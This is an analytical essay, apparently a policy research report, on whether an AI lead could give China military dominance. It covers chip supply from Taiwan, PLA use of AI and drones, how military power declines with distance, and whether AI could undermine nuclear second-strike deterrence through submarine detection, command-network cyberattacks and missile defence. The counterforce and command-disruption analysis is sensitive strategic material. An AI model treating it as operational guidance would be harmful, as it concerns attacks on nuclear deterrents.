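How quickly output would fall is uncertain. Stocks of parts and chemicals might keep some lines going for months, and lines for older chips might last longer. Some TSMC engineers would flee or refuse to work, and others might cooperate. China already makes fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines, so its chipmakers could learn a lot from captured equipment and from anyone willing to explain it. Over five or ten years, that knowledge might be worth more than the chips made in the first months of control.

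A blockade, a missile strike or sabotage by retreating defenders could stop chip production in Taiwan far more easily than an invader could keep it going. Destroying the factories would give an advantage to whichever side depended less on them. American AI companies get nearly all their best chips from Taiwan. American export rules bar Chinese companies from buying TSMC's best AI chips. Chinese companies already rely more on domestic factories and would lose a smaller share of their new supply.

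### How far denial would change the balance

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the US-aligned states (the United States, its treaty allies and its close partners, including Taiwan) have a compute stock of 100 units and add 100 a year, 90 of them from Taiwan. China has a stock of 20 and adds 20 a year from its own factories. The starting ratio of 5 to 1 matches Segal's estimate of the American and Chinese shares of the world's AI chip clusters. The table shows the position after two years under different assumptions.

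| Assumption | US-aligned stock | Chinese stock | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's output continues | 300 | 60 | 5 to 1 |
| Taiwan's output stops | 120 | 60 | 2 to 1 |
| It stops, and nobody can package chips made elsewhere | 100 | 60 | 1.7 to 1 |
| It stops, but plants elsewhere make 30 a year | 160 | 60 | 2.7 to 1 |
| It stops, and Chinese output falls by half | 120 | 40 | 3 to 1 |
| China captures the plants and runs them at full output | 120 | 240 | 1 to 2 |

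China pulls ahead within two years only if it captures Taiwan's chip factories and they keep running at full output, which is the least likely case. If Taiwan's output stops, China draws level after eight years, provided that nobody builds new factories in the meantime.

TSMC's plans for Arizona roughly match the row with 30 a year, although they apply to its newest chips rather than all AI chips. With that much production and packaging outside Taiwan, China would never catch up at these rates, because the US-aligned states would still add more each year than China. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants to move about 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States, which would put 46 a year outside Taiwan and leave a ratio of 3.2 to 1. China would therefore gain less by cutting off Taiwan as Arizona gets closer to full production.

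Chinese output might well fall by half in a war, since Chinese chip factories also use foreign machines and parts, and the suppliers' governments would probably stop all sales. However, the example leaves out that old chips wear out and new ones are faster. Both make current production matter more, which would help China if it were making 20 a year against 10. The ratio of compute between the leading AI companies would also differ from the ratio between countries. If American labs began with 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, as the Institute for Progress estimates, and all the growth rates stayed in proportion, the American labs would still have more than six times as much after two years without Taiwan.

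Cutting off American access to Taiwan's chips might help China most if China already had better models. American labs could use their larger supply of chips to catch up, but they would do so more slowly without new chips from Taiwan. A blockade could then extend China's lead by months or years, which might matter greatly if AI progress had become very fast.

### The silicon shield and the cost of a war

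Many Taiwanese believe that their chip industry protects them from attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Stopping Taiwan's factories would damage China's own economy and give other countries a strong reason to help Taiwan. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in January 2026 that a blockade or the destruction of Taiwan's chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse". According to Jacobs, a 2022 report for the American semiconductor industry forecast that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US output by 11 per cent.

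However, Taiwan's chip industry may be giving the island less protection than before. The Financial Times column argues that American export controls have encouraged China to build its own chip supply chain and may have reduced what China would lose by disrupting Taiwan's. The new chip plants in Arizona could also weaken America's economic reason to defend the island.

In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The threat would remove one possible reward of conquest, but it would not deter a government that wanted Taiwan for national or military reasons, or one that would be content to see the factories gone. Carrying out the threat would also wreck Taiwan's most important industry. In 2023, when an American congressman raised the idea of blowing up TSMC, Taiwan's defence minister said his forces would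 not tolerate it.

China's expected losses go far beyond chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut output in the first year by about 10 per cent worldwide, nearly 17 per cent in China and nearly 7 per cent in the United States. It estimated that a blockade would cut output by about 9 per cent in China and 3 per cent in the United States. China would suffer more because it would lose much of its trade with rich countries. Such estimates depend heavily on how long the fighting lasts and which countries impose sanctions. The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* notes that governments would disagree about who started the conflict, and that their reactions would affect China's economy.

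If these figures are roughly right, a war could narrow America's lead in compute but widen its lead in total output. China's leaders might accept that trade-off if they expected AI to decide the wider contest soon, but it would leave China worse off if the contest lasted for decades.

### What control of Taiwan would open to China

If Taiwan joined China peacefully and TSMC kept its suppliers, Beijing could decide which foreign companies got the best chips. This would give it very strong leverage, because Nvidia and Apple have no comparable supplier. But the Netherlands, Japan and the United States could respond by withholding machines, chemicals and software, which would reduce the supply of chips for everyone. China could probably use its leverage to win concessions on tariffs or export controls, but it could hardly make the United States give up its alliances or nuclear weapons.

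Conquering Taiwan would let Chinese submarines and aircraft operate from the island's east coast, which faces the deep waters of the open Pacific, and threaten the sea routes that carry Japan's oil. If the United States then withdrew from the region, Japan and the Philippines would find it very hard to resist China alone, and China could come to dominate the region. If American forces stayed in Japan, China would have to hold a damaged island within range of their missiles, after losing much of the fleet it needed to expand beyond Taiwan.

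Honolulu is more than 8,000 kilometres from Taiwan, and San Diego is about 11,000. If China took control of Taiwan, American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, and American nuclear submarines would still be at sea.

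## Military superiority in the Western Pacific and the limits of reach beyond it

The PLA is strongest near China, where its aircraft fly from many airfields, its missile crews fire from land and its data travels over buried cables. Much of AI's benefit there could come from better use of weapons China already has. To fight on the far side of the Pacific or in the Atlantic, the PLA would also need long-range ships, supply lines and governments willing to host its forces.

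### What AI could add near home

To hit a ship, a missile crew needs its current position. An aircraft carrier moving at 30 knots can travel 28 kilometres in half an hour. AI can shorten the delay between detecting a ship and firing at it by comparing radar echoes, satellite images and radio signals, identifying which come from the same ship, and matching that ship to a missile battery within range.

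China already has plenty of sensors. The Department of War's annual assessment, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), reports that China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance or reconnaissance by the end of 2024, and radars that can probably detect ships well beyond the first island chain. The department thinks Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500–2,000 nautical miles (2,800–3,700 kilometres) from the mainland, which includes Guam. But it expects that in a missile campaign against Taiwan, the PLA would struggle to assess the damage fast enough to order a follow-up strike, because that requires close coordination.

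By late 2026, public evidence showed that the PLA was buying, testing and training with AI for these tasks, but not that AI could run targeting across a whole theatre of war or guide a swarm through a defended fleet. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to potential suppliers in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to combine data from different sensors, pick out submarines in sonar recordings and help officers choose targets. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (320 kilometres). The PLA hopes that such software will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes rather than equipment ready for war.

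*Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's CSET, covers 338 suppliers with PLA contracts for AI-related goods and services. Nearly three-quarters of them reported no state ownership, so progress in China's commercial AI could reach the military fairly quickly. The South China Morning Post's *China’s growing civilian defence AI ties will challenge US, report says* reports that one drone maker in Chengdu sold the PLA a full combat system.

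The PLA is also training pilots to work with "loyal wingmen", drones that fly and fight alongside a crewed aircraft. In November 2026, Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026) reported that young fighter pilots in the PLA's southern command were practising with simulated ones. In November 2025, the air force released video of a real GJ-11 stealth drone flying in formation with a J-20 fighter, according to UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to fighter pilot training*. Flying in formation for a video is much easier than fighting together while an enemy jams the radio link.

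Massed drones would suit a war near home, because cheap drones usually have short ranges. In March 2026, state television showed the Atlas system, which launches a swarm from a ground vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) quotes the state-owned electronics company CETC as warning that a swarm can look impressive without being effective in combat. CETC says swarms still have trouble where an enemy blocks their signals. The video *When Drones Swoop* (China Military Online, 2026) shows army drones finding and striking an uncrewed boat at sea, though human pilots may have been flying the drones. In August 2026, a Chinese team set a world record with 116 underwater drones in a pool. *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* (Hively, 2026) gives their range as about 18 miles (29 kilometres).

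AI may help as much with logistics and maintenance. Planners could use it to test thousands of schedules for loading ships and moving fuel, and maintenance crews could use it to replace parts before they fail. The Pentagon is almost certain that the PLA is adding AI to its wargames, but it is not known how well AI would plan a real campaign.

If all of this worked, American surface ships and aircraft would be in much greater danger anywhere within about 3,000 kilometres of China, and the United States might be unable to supply Japan or the Philippines in a war. That could be enough for regional dominance. But American and Japanese forces would also use AI to hide their ships, confuse Chinese sensors and direct their own drones, so the PLA would have to improve faster than they did.

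### Bases, ships and supplies

Since 2008 the Chinese navy has kept ships in the Gulf of Aden to protect merchant vessels from pirates. This is its first lasting operation outside the Asia-Pacific. It takes only a few ships, and the pirates can't sink them.

China's only acknowledged overseas base is in Djibouti. The US Department of War says that by 2024 the base had not supported any evacuation of civilians or helped in the nearby Red Sea crisis, when Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking ships. Djibouti also hosts American, French and Japanese forces, so China could hardly rely on the base in a war with the United States. In April 2025, China and Cambodia opened a joint logistics and training centre at Cambodia's Ream naval base. Both governments deny that China can station forces there, although Chinese warships had been using the pier continuously before the opening. Ream lies on the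 Gulf of Thailand, so it helps China more within South-East Asia than beyond it.

The Pentagon lists 20 other countries where China has probably considered a base, including Cuba, Angola and Equatorial Guinea. Gabon's president said in 2025 that China was interested in a base there. But potential hosts worry about their sovereignty and their relations with the United States. The PLA also lacks a systematic command structure for forces overseas.

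China has three aircraft carriers and, the Pentagon reports, aims to have nine by 2035. As a rule of thumb, a navy can keep about a third of its carriers deployed at once, because the others are in repair or training. Nine carriers would therefore give China about three deployed across the Western Pacific, the Indian Ocean and everywhere else. The United States has 11, so it can keep three or four deployed. Either navy could deploy more for a few months by postponing repairs. Travel also takes up part of a distant deployment, since a voyage of 10,000 kilometres at 15 knots takes 15 days each way.

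China's current carriers and their escorts burn oil, so supply ships must refuel them on long voyages. China has roughly a dozen large replenishment ships, while the United States has about 30 and can use many allied ports. In September 2026 the supply ship *Qinghaihu* took part in drills near Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea (Fan and Liang, 2026, *‘Qinghaihu’ replenishment ship, WZ-7 drone join South China Sea military-coast guard drills*). If China lost a supply ship there, the fleet could go home to refuel, but the same loss in the South Atlantic could strand a carrier group thousands of kilometres from a friendly port.

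Aircraft have a similar problem. Many Chinese fighters can reach Taiwan without refuelling, but none can cross the Pacific without tanker aircraft. The US Air Force has more than 400 tankers, while China probably has a few dozen.

Submarines can go further without protection, but most of China's are diesel-electric boats, which are slow over long distances and must regularly come near the surface to run their engines. To reach the open Pacific, they must also pass through straits where American and Japanese forces listen for them. China's nuclear-powered submarines are better suited to distant waters, but Probasco and colleagues note that American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones.

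### Combat experience and the purges

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam, and it has never had to supply a fleet far from home under enemy attack. *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023) gives the Russo-Japanese War as one of three cases in which power projection, doctrine and readiness helped an outmatched country win or force a stalemate. In 1904 Russia sent its Baltic Fleet on a seven-month voyage of about 33,000 kilometres to fight Japan. The fleet took on coal from German ships because few neutral ports would let it stay, and the Japanese navy destroyed most of the fleet in two days.

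Xi Jinping has also removed dozens of senior officers since 2023. By early 2025, eight of the 42 military members chosen for the Communist Party's Central Committee in October 2022 had lost their posts or were under investigation. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general. Corruption has damaged officers' careers, and the Pentagon also connects it to faulty lids on missile silos and possibly to the sinking of a new submarine at its pier.

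Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, says the Pentagon expects the purges to disrupt the PLA in the short term but perhaps make it more disciplined and capable later. He cautions that much of the Pentagon's information stops in late 2024 or early 2025, before the most recent removals.

AI could advise inexperienced commanders, but only if it had accurate data. In March 2024, General He Weidong, then one of the PLA's top commanders, criticised poor equipment and false reports to the military leadership. A year later, investigators reportedly detained him. Officers who fear a purge may also avoid acting without orders, which would handicap a captain out of contact in the Atlantic more than one near the Chinese coast.

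### The loss-of-strength gradient

The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) that a country's military strength declines as its forces move away from home, and he called the rate of decline the "loss-of-strength gradient". Logistics in War's *The furthest the weakest how logistics creates national power* (2018) explains that supply lines become longer and more complex with distance, which leaves less strength for fighting.

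*Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes Boulding's chart of a world with only two countries, one at each end of a line. Each country's strength is greatest at its own end and slopes down towards the other. The countries are equally strong where the two slopes cross. In the simplest version, a country loses a fixed amount of strength for every 1,000 kilometres from home.

The table uses invented numbers for a Chinese force fighting 10,000 kilometres away against a defender whose strength at home is 100.

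| Chinese force | Strength at home | Loss per 1,000 km | Strength at 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an AI lead | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| AI makes it stronger | 140 | 5 | 90 |
| AI also reduces the loss | 140 | 3 | 110 |

With a strength of 140 and a loss of 5 per 1,000 kilometres, China would still be weaker than the defender on the defender's coast, but it could control most of the ocean between them. If the defender lost strength at the same rate, the two would be equal about 9,000 kilometres from China. If China also reduced its loss to 3, it would be stronger all the way to the defender's coast, unless the defender used AI to raise its strength from 100 to more than 110.

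These results depend on distance removing a fixed amount of strength. It might instead remove a share, because a larger force needs more fuel and ammunition. If half were lost over 10,000 kilometres, a force of 140 would arrive with 70 rather than 90. A single number also cannot fully describe a military's strength, since a force might be very good at sinking ships and poor at landing troops.

### What could flatten the gradient

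Boulding himself came to think that distance mattered less. Military Wiki quotes him on "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile". China's DF-27 missile, a recent example, has a range of 5,000–8,000 kilometres and can attack ships as well as land targets, according to Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*. At its maximum range it could hit Hawaii, Alaska and part of the mainland United States. But flying that far would take close to half an hour, so hitting a moving ship would require fresh satellite data during the flight. An American president would also have to decide whether an approaching missile was nuclear.

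Distance affects satellites less than any other military equipment, because they pass over distant oceans as easily as over the Taiwan Strait. But they need ground stations in suitable places. China has more space infrastructure in Latin America and the Caribbean than anywhere else outside its own territory, and the governments there could close it.

Uncrewed vessels need no food or rest, so they could stay at sea longer, and China could lose them without losing sailors. They would still need fuel, repairs and ammunition. The small underwater drones in the record-breaking pool display are far from able to cross an ocean.

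China is the world's largest commercial shipbuilder, and AI-run factories might let it build warships much faster. Faster shipbuilding would mainly increase its strength at home, but extra tankers and supply ships would also reduce how much strength it loses with distance. Cheap production might also help China's opponents. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends Boulding's theory and tests it in an experiment, in which players were more likely to end up with uncontested territories when the fixed cost of entering a conflict was higher. If drones make fighting cheaper, more countries may be able to contest distant seas, which would make those seas harder for China to dominate.

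### Striking at a distance and taking control

China could destroy a port with missiles from thousands of kilometres away, but it would need forces nearby to control who used it. In 1991, Iraqi forces left Kuwait only after a ground offensive, even though an American-led coalition had bombed them for more than five weeks. From late 2023, the Houthis drove many shipping companies away from the Red Sea with missiles and drones, but they had no navy that could patrol it or protect ships there from a stronger power.

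Long-range strike capability alone could give China considerable leverage. It might threaten to strike Australian ports, for example, unless Australia closed its bases to American forces. Australia might agree, or it might ask for more American protection.

The best argument that AI would make distance matter less is that it could let China build and run a large fleet without crews. AI-run factories could build thousands of uncrewed submarines and supply vessels, satellites could guide them, and AI could organise their refuelling and repair at sea. Many of today's bases serve crews and the complicated ships and aircraft they operate, so a fleet without crews might need few ports. It might also wait for months off an enemy's coast and accept heavy losses. Chinese missiles could damage American bases in Guam and Hawaii, making it harder for the United States to fight near China. With a large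 enough lead in both AI and manufacturing, China might then conceivably be able to blockade distant islands or sink ships near California without a foreign base.

Even an uncrewed fleet would be far more effective with a port nearby, because machines break down at sea and supply vessels on a long route are easy targets. The government of Cuba or Gabon, for example, would have to agree to host a base, knowing that it could make the country a target. China might offer money or cheap AI services in return, but the host could still change its mind in a crisis, as American allies have done. If China forced a weak country to accept a base, it would need troops to protect the base from local people as well as from the United States.

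The defenders would also have much shorter supply lines and could use many of the same cheap weapons. A drone with a range of 30 kilometres could be very useful to Americans defending Honolulu, but a Chinese commander in the Western Pacific could not reach the city with it.

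## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

Even if China built a fleet that could fight near the California coast, the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation for an attack. To impose terms on Washington by force, China would have to remove that threat, or weaken it so much that American leaders gave in.

### What a second strike protects

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Attacking such a state would be suicidal, whatever other advantages the attacker had. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that contests between nuclear powers therefore depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about the outcome will accept a higher risk of nuclear war to get its way.

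Suppose two countries dispute a province, and each would lose 1,000 units of value in a nuclear war. The weaker country owns the province and values it at 100, so it would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of war to keep it. The stronger country values it at 20, so it would accept only a 2 per cent risk. If each can take steps that might get out of control, such as putting missiles on alert, the stronger country should back down first. Doubling the stronger country's army would not change these numbers, but destroying the weaker country's nuclear weapons would, because the stronger country would then have much less to lose from a war.

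The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot make Russia give up anything its leaders consider vital. Winter-Levy also pointed out that the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the two countries still have little power to coerce it.

Nuclear weapons protect a country's allies and distant interests much less well than its own territory. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a nuclear exchange. The paper argues that if the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Japan is a harder case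 because Washington has promised to defend it, but in a crisis an American president would have to decide whether to risk a nuclear attack on Los Angeles to protect Tokyo. China might therefore achieve regional dominance while the American arsenal remained intact.

### The Chinese and American arsenals

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), part of the Federation of American Scientists' Nuclear Notebook series, estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The United States has roughly 3,700 in its military stockpile and keeps about 1,700 of them on missiles or at bomber bases, while China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. American officials have told the researchers that Chinese submarines carry warheads on some patrols, but nobody has confirmed this.

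The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues think this is feasible but are wary of the Pentagon's method, which seems to extend the 2019–2023 growth rate to 2030, even though the Pentagon reported slower production in 2024. They can reproduce the current American estimate of more than 600 warheads only by assigning as many as 160 to new missile silos. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 of these silos, but the researchers have seen no widespread loading in commercial satellite images.

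Earlier American forecasts of China's arsenal were much too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it predicted over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's count for 2020 was in the low 200s. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but a much larger arsenal would need new production. Even the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon once forecast for 2035 would be less than half of the American stockpile.

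Much of the build-up makes China's forces harder to destroy. China has been building about 350 new silos, most of them deep inland and out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. It has also launched early-warning satellites, which could let it fire its missiles before an enemy's warheads landed. Another part of the arsenal is for use within the region. The researchers assign roughly 100 warheads to regional missiles, though with significant uncertainty. The Pentagon thinks China is probably also seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, less than that of the Hiroshima bomb.

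The US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review warned that a larger arsenal could give China new ways to coerce American allies in the region. Kristensen and colleagues add that it could also make Chinese leaders less afraid of losing their weapons, and so less likely to overreact. Both effects could occur together, because leaders who were confident they could retaliate might be calmer about a surprise attack but more willing to risk a war over Taiwan. The build-up therefore looks more useful for protecting China while it pressures its neighbours than for forcing terms on the United States.

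China's current arsenal is certainly too small to disarm the United States, which has 450 silos for land-based missiles, about 400 of them loaded. If China aimed two warheads at each silo, as nuclear planners often assume an attacker would, it would need 900. Better guidance, which AI might help to design, could reduce the number to one per silo, but that would still use most of the arsenal.

### What China would have to destroy

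Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways for a state to escape retaliation. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or intercept the missiles that survive. Most writing on the subject is about the United States doing this to China. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers a counterforce strike by either country, meaning an attack intended to destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they can be used.

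China would have an easier task than the United States in one respect, because it would not have to find missiles on trucks. China keeps some of its own missiles on trucks, and an American attacker would have to find them on roads and in tunnels across a vast country. The United States has none, partly because the public would not have accepted nuclear weapons on its highways. China already knows where the American silos, bomber bases and submarine ports are, so in peacetime it would have to search only for the eight or nine missile submarines that the United States normally has at sea.

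But China would also have to hit the silos before the missiles left them. A missile from China takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and American satellites would detect the launch almost immediately. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could bring its submarines close to the coast and fire missiles on low, flat paths, reaching even inland targets within about ten minutes. He thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

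Chinese submarines would struggle to get into position because they would first have to pass undetected through the monitored straits of the first island chain. Those that carry nuclear missiles usually patrol in protected waters near China. If several appeared off the American coast at once, Washington would probably raise its alert level and send more submarines to sea. China could instead hide nuclear weapons in orbit, perhaps disguised as ordinary satellites. This would violate the Outer Space Treaty and would fail if American intelligence discovered it.

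The American silos might be vulnerable anyway. A White House official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm actual nuclear explosions before retaliating, although presidents have kept the option of launching earlier. If the United States waited, it could lose most of its land-based missiles and its bombers on the ground. The submarines at sea would then have to provide most of the retaliation. A typical American missile submarine carries 20 missiles with a total of about 90 warheads, so eight submarines could carry about 720.

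Global dominance would also require China to overcome the deterrents of the other nuclear powers. Britain and France each keep at least one missile submarine at sea. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and, unlike the United States, road-mobile missiles.

### Finding the submarines

Seawater blocks radar and absorbs most light, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Low-frequency sound travels furthest, but currents and temperature differences distort it, and ships and waves add noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that in 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

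To disarm the United States, China would have to find every submarine at the same moment. Suppose eight are at sea and China has a 90 per cent chance of finding each, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all eight is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 per cent. The table also shows the result for 12 submarines, roughly the number the United States could send to sea in a crisis if those in long-term repair stayed in port.

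| Chance of finding each | Chance of finding all 8 | Chance of finding all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 28% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 99.87% | 99% | 98% |

To be 99 per cent sure of finding all eight, China would therefore need about a 99.87 per cent chance of finding each one. It would also have to destroy every submarine it found. If it found them all and had a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, its chance of sinking all eight would be about 66 per cent.

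A breakthrough in sensing could make these calculations far too pessimistic about China's chances. In them, finding one submarine does not change the chance of finding the next. But if a new satellite could detect the faint wake that a submarine leaves on the surface, it might work against all eight, because they have similar hulls and travel at similar speeds. In the extreme case, the method would have a 90 per cent chance of working against every submarine and a 10 per cent chance of working against none. China's chance of finding all eight would then rise from 43 to 90 per cent. But if the method failed, all eight submarines would survive, with about 720 warheads. The Americans might also defeat it with a single change, such as ordering every crew to go slower and deeper.

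Pimpale doubts that any one method would be enough and expects an attacker to combine several. Radar satellites could look for submarines' wakes by day or night and through cloud. Lasers on satellites could detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, and he reports that China is working on a system that could reach 500 metres. Lasers need clear skies, however, and neither radar nor lasers work through sea ice. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines the satellites had found. Small drones have limited power and noisy engines, though AI could help them operate without instructions.

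He also mentions a Chinese magnetic detector, developed in 2017, that could sense a submarine from six kilometres away. A magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance reduces it to an eighth. A detector with that range covers about 113 square kilometres, so China would need nearly 1.5 million of them to watch the whole Pacific, which covers about 165 million square kilometres. The device would be more useful for tracking a submarine whose rough position China already knew.

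The United States came close to solving this problem during the Cold War. Its underwater microphones detected Soviet submarines passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and its attack submarines then followed them. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later said he had known exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. But Soviet submarines were easier to track because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, whereas American missile submarines leave bases in Washington State and Georgia and are soon in the open ocean.

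The public evidence on China's anti-submarine forces mostly concerns waters near China. The navy has patrol aircraft, many small warships that tow sonar, and sensors on the bed of the South China Sea. Winter-Levy notes that China can use such networks to protect its own missile submarines, which stay fairly close to China. In the 2010s the Pentagon repeatedly judged that China lacked a strong capability against submarines in deep water. China has improved since then, and the PLA's requests for AI to analyse sonar recordings show that it wants to improve further. No public evidence shows that China can follow an American missile submarine across the Pacific, though it would have good reason to keep such an ability secret.

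Experts disagree about whether AI would do more to help find submarines or to hide them. Winter-Levy cites work by the physicist Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. A navy can jam sensors, play recordings of submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers, or use its own AI to plan safer routes. Pimpale replies that a large AI lead would help one side far more than the other, and thinks a leader could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years. He concedes that no country can plausibly find all of another's submarines today.

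### Cutting the chain of command

If China could not destroy every submarine, it might try to stop the launch order from reaching the rest. According to Lalwani, the American command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI could help find flaws in their software or track mobile command posts. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken the network, but the hardest to assess. Chinese hackers have already entered American civilian systems, but nuclear command networks are probably much better protected.

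China would have to enter these networks long before the war and stay there unnoticed. If the Americans discovered the intrusion, they could fix the flaw that allowed it, or might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. China also could not test its malware on the real network. It would have to build a replica of a system whose details are secret, and might discover an error in the replica only after the missiles had launched.

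The network also has many backups. Some bunkers are as deep as 700 metres, and aircraft can send orders to submarines if ground stations are lost. British submarine commanders also carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. Killing the American president might delay a response, but Pimpale warns that it would also remove the person most able to surrender. An attack on the command network would probably gain China some time, perhaps enough to hit more silos, but the submarines could stay hidden for weeks while the Americans restored contact.

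### Intercepting what survives

Attackers have long had the advantage over missile defences because of the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out a dollar of the other's spending. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives an example in which a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the country buying interceptors would soon run out of money. Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million. With such a lead, China could cancel out each new American missile for a tenth of what the missile cost.

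Pimpale expects this because much of the cost of aerospace equipment is for engineering, testing and paperwork. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28–48 per cent of spending, administration and sales took 21–22 per cent, and production took the remaining 31–51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by only roughly half to two-thirds, so a tenfold saving would also require far cheaper production. Pimpale thinks this is possible, since production also employs many engineers and the parts are often overpriced. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

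The United States has only 44 interceptors designed to protect the whole country, each with about a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. His longer essay puts the 2011 price at about $70 million each, which he thinks AI could reduce to about $3 million. China has no publicly known nationwide system, so it would have to start almost from scratch.

Suppose one American submarine escaped a Chinese attack and fired 90 warheads. If China's interceptors were as reliable as the American ones, it would have to fire 12 at each warhead, or 1,080 in all, to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping every warhead. Those interceptors would cost about $76 billion at the old price and about $3 billion at the new one. But if ten convincing decoys accompanied each warhead, China would need nearly 12,000 interceptors, which would cost about $36 billion even at the new price. The calculation also assumes that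 interceptors fail independently, but a software flaw that made one miss would probably make the other 11 miss too.

Pimpale would add interceptors in orbit, which could hit a missile just after launch, before it released its warheads and decoys. He estimates that 100,000 of them would cost about $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. He assumes a launch price of $100 per kilogram, which depends on SpaceX reusing its Starship rocket. China would need an equally cheap rocket. At the current price of about $1,600 per kilogram, launching the interceptors would cost $160 billion.

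China might also need more interceptors. Most of them would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment, so Pimpale assumes that China would need 10,000 in orbit for each missile fired from the same place. On that basis, 100,000 interceptors could stop ten missiles, but an American submarine carries 20. Winter-Levy mentions a very different estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The estimates are for different systems, neither of which has been built, but the gap between them shows how much Pimpale's case depends on AI making everything cheaper.

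The argument also depends on American missiles and decoys not getting cheaper. If American AI were only months behind, the United States could use it to reduce their cost. In Pimpale's example, if the cost of a missile fell to $100,000 and that of an interceptor to $1 million, an interceptor would again cost ten times as much as a missile. American labs would probably have more compute for this work than Chinese labs.

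Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the attacking missiles to keep their advantage for other reasons too. Submarines can fire from unexpected directions, and some new missiles can manoeuvre in flight. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but only if it had good data from earlier tests, and the United States could distort its own tests to mislead Chinese systems. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone or smuggled into a port by agents.

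### Acting on an untestable claim

Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and stake the country's survival on it. A Chinese leader would face the same choice about American submarines. The PLA could test a radar satellite or an interceptor, but it could not rehearse an attack on every American silo and submarine at once. After years of false reports and purges in the PLA, a Chinese leader might be especially slow to believe such a claim.

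A leader might still attack without complete certainty. If China destroyed 90 per cent of America's deployed warheads, about 170 would remain. Winter-Levy says most academic experts think an attack that left so many warheads would be pointless, because retaliation would still be devastating. But American nuclear planners have generally seen a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20, a view known as damage limitation. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments may be more willing to accept such losses.

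Even an imperfect ability to disarm the United States could give China leverage. In the earlier example, the stronger country would accept only a 2 per cent risk of war for a province it valued at 20. If it could reduce its losses in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 200, it would accept a 10 per cent risk, the same as its rival. China might then win more disputes over places that matter less to Americans than to the Chinese. But if China demanded something that Americans valued at 900, such as control of their own government, they would accept a 90 per cent risk of war rather than give in.

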